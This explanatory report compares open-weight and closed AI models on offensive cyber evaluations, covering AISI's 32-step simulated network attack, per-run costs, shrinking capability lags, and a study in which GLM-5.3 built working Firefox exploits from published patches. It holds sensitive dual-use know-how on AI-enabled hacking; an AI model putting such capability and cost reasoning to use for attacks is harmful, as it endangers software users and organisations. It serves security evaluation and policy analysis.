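AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, reverse-engineering programs and breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight usually require over ten years' experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

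The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| 32-step attack | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
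| Cost of a full run of the 32-step attack | About $46 | $1.19 |

AISI concludes that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. There is better evidence that the lag is short than that it has shrunk, because the two ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models.

The 32-step attack is also weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has few such simulations. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI warns against applying the result to other fields, such as biology.

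A full run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, enough for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. On short tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who can try repeatedly without anyone noticing may therefore prefer a cheaper model that fails more often.

### Later measurements

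Kimi K3 came out the same month. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Comparing only first successes understates the lag, because the best closed models were by then completing the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

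The security company Irregular found a similar pattern on its multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model could solve any of them at the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 still solved none, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records the first success by an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment.

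Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. The Straits Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, put it at around four months. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several cyber tests.

The disagreement matters because closed models improved sharply in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. A four-month lag would put GLM-5.3, launched in August, level with closed models from that month, while a lag of six or seven months would put it level with those from January or February, before the jumps. The ExploitBench comparison with Mythos Preview favours the shorter estimate, at least for building attacks on known flaws.

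In November 2026, WIRED reported that the testing company Vals had compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of the report, the OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the goals in two simulated company networks and the DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another. The OpenAI model achieved 27 of the 31 goals in that scenario, and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. A run cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

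These results suggest that access controls on the OpenAI model limit someone attacking a simple network relatively little and someone attacking a complicated one more, but two scenarios are too few to estimate how much.

The lag also varies by subject. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber skills but six months behind in overall capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag in general capability of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI measured in October 2025. So the narrowing lag AISI found in cybersecurity doesn't reflect a general trend.

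### The lag as preparation time

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use that time. Fasano and colleagues report that its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open-weight models arrived.

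It is hard to tell how many of these flaws the partners would have found anyway. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 large US companies in the project. The companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms would predict, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic also chose the participants, so it is harder to attribute the difference to the model.

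After defenders find and repair a flaw, users still need time to install the repair. For the hospital that takes 90 days to do so, a lag of seven months leaves defenders about 120 days to find and repair a flaw early enough to protect the hospital. Shortening the lag to four months, a cut of less than half, reduces that time by three-quarters, to about 30 days.

Repairs can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose developers publish source code repairs before users receive them. Using only information available at the time, the model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

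Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier experiments. That upfront spending is well over the $30,000 limit in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, although an attacker could share the preparation with others once it was done. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

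Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Otherwise, a programme that gives defenders a head start may also supply attackers with thousands of clues.

Some people doubt that the head start prevented much harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine. He had expected cyber risk to accelerate rather than jump suddenly, and pointed out that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He also notes that an attacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit a malicious page.

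Lambert largely stands by this view but says he is nervous about it after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks in October. A quiet month is weak evidence in either direction, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice a break-in for months. The October disclosures are ambiguous too, since defenders use the same models to find and report flaws.

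### Whether the lag will last

Open models' lag behind closed ones could stay the same in months while the difference in capability grows. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take human experts. The length of task that the best models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. If both trends continued, the gap would grow from about 90 minutes when the best closed models manage three-hour tasks to about 12 hours when they manage 24-hour tasks.

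The larger gap would protect people only from attacks that need the extra capability. Open models could not carry out an attack equivalent to ten hours of expert work in the first case, but they could in the second. Spending more on tokens may also make up for some of the difference. In the same study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens raised the length of task it could complete from about three hours to more than ten.

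Open-weight developers are still advancing quickly. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about two weeks after launching it as a hosted service. In the company's own tests, the model beat GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts its cyber capabilities only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the lag was again about five months.

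Closed models have also advanced. Help Net Security reports that when GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network, they designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Peter Haigh forecasts comparable open-weight models during 2027. That fits the recent lag between closed and open-weight models, but the new closed models may be harder to match than those of early 2026.

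How far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones depends heavily on decisions by a few companies and governments. Less distillation would slow open-weight developers to the extent that they rely on it. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and Alibaba withheld those of its latest flagship. If other Chinese developers also delayed or withheld weights, whether by choice or because of export controls, the lag could lengthen quickly. But attackers would still have GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so safeguards on hosted models would protect only against misuse that those two models can't support.
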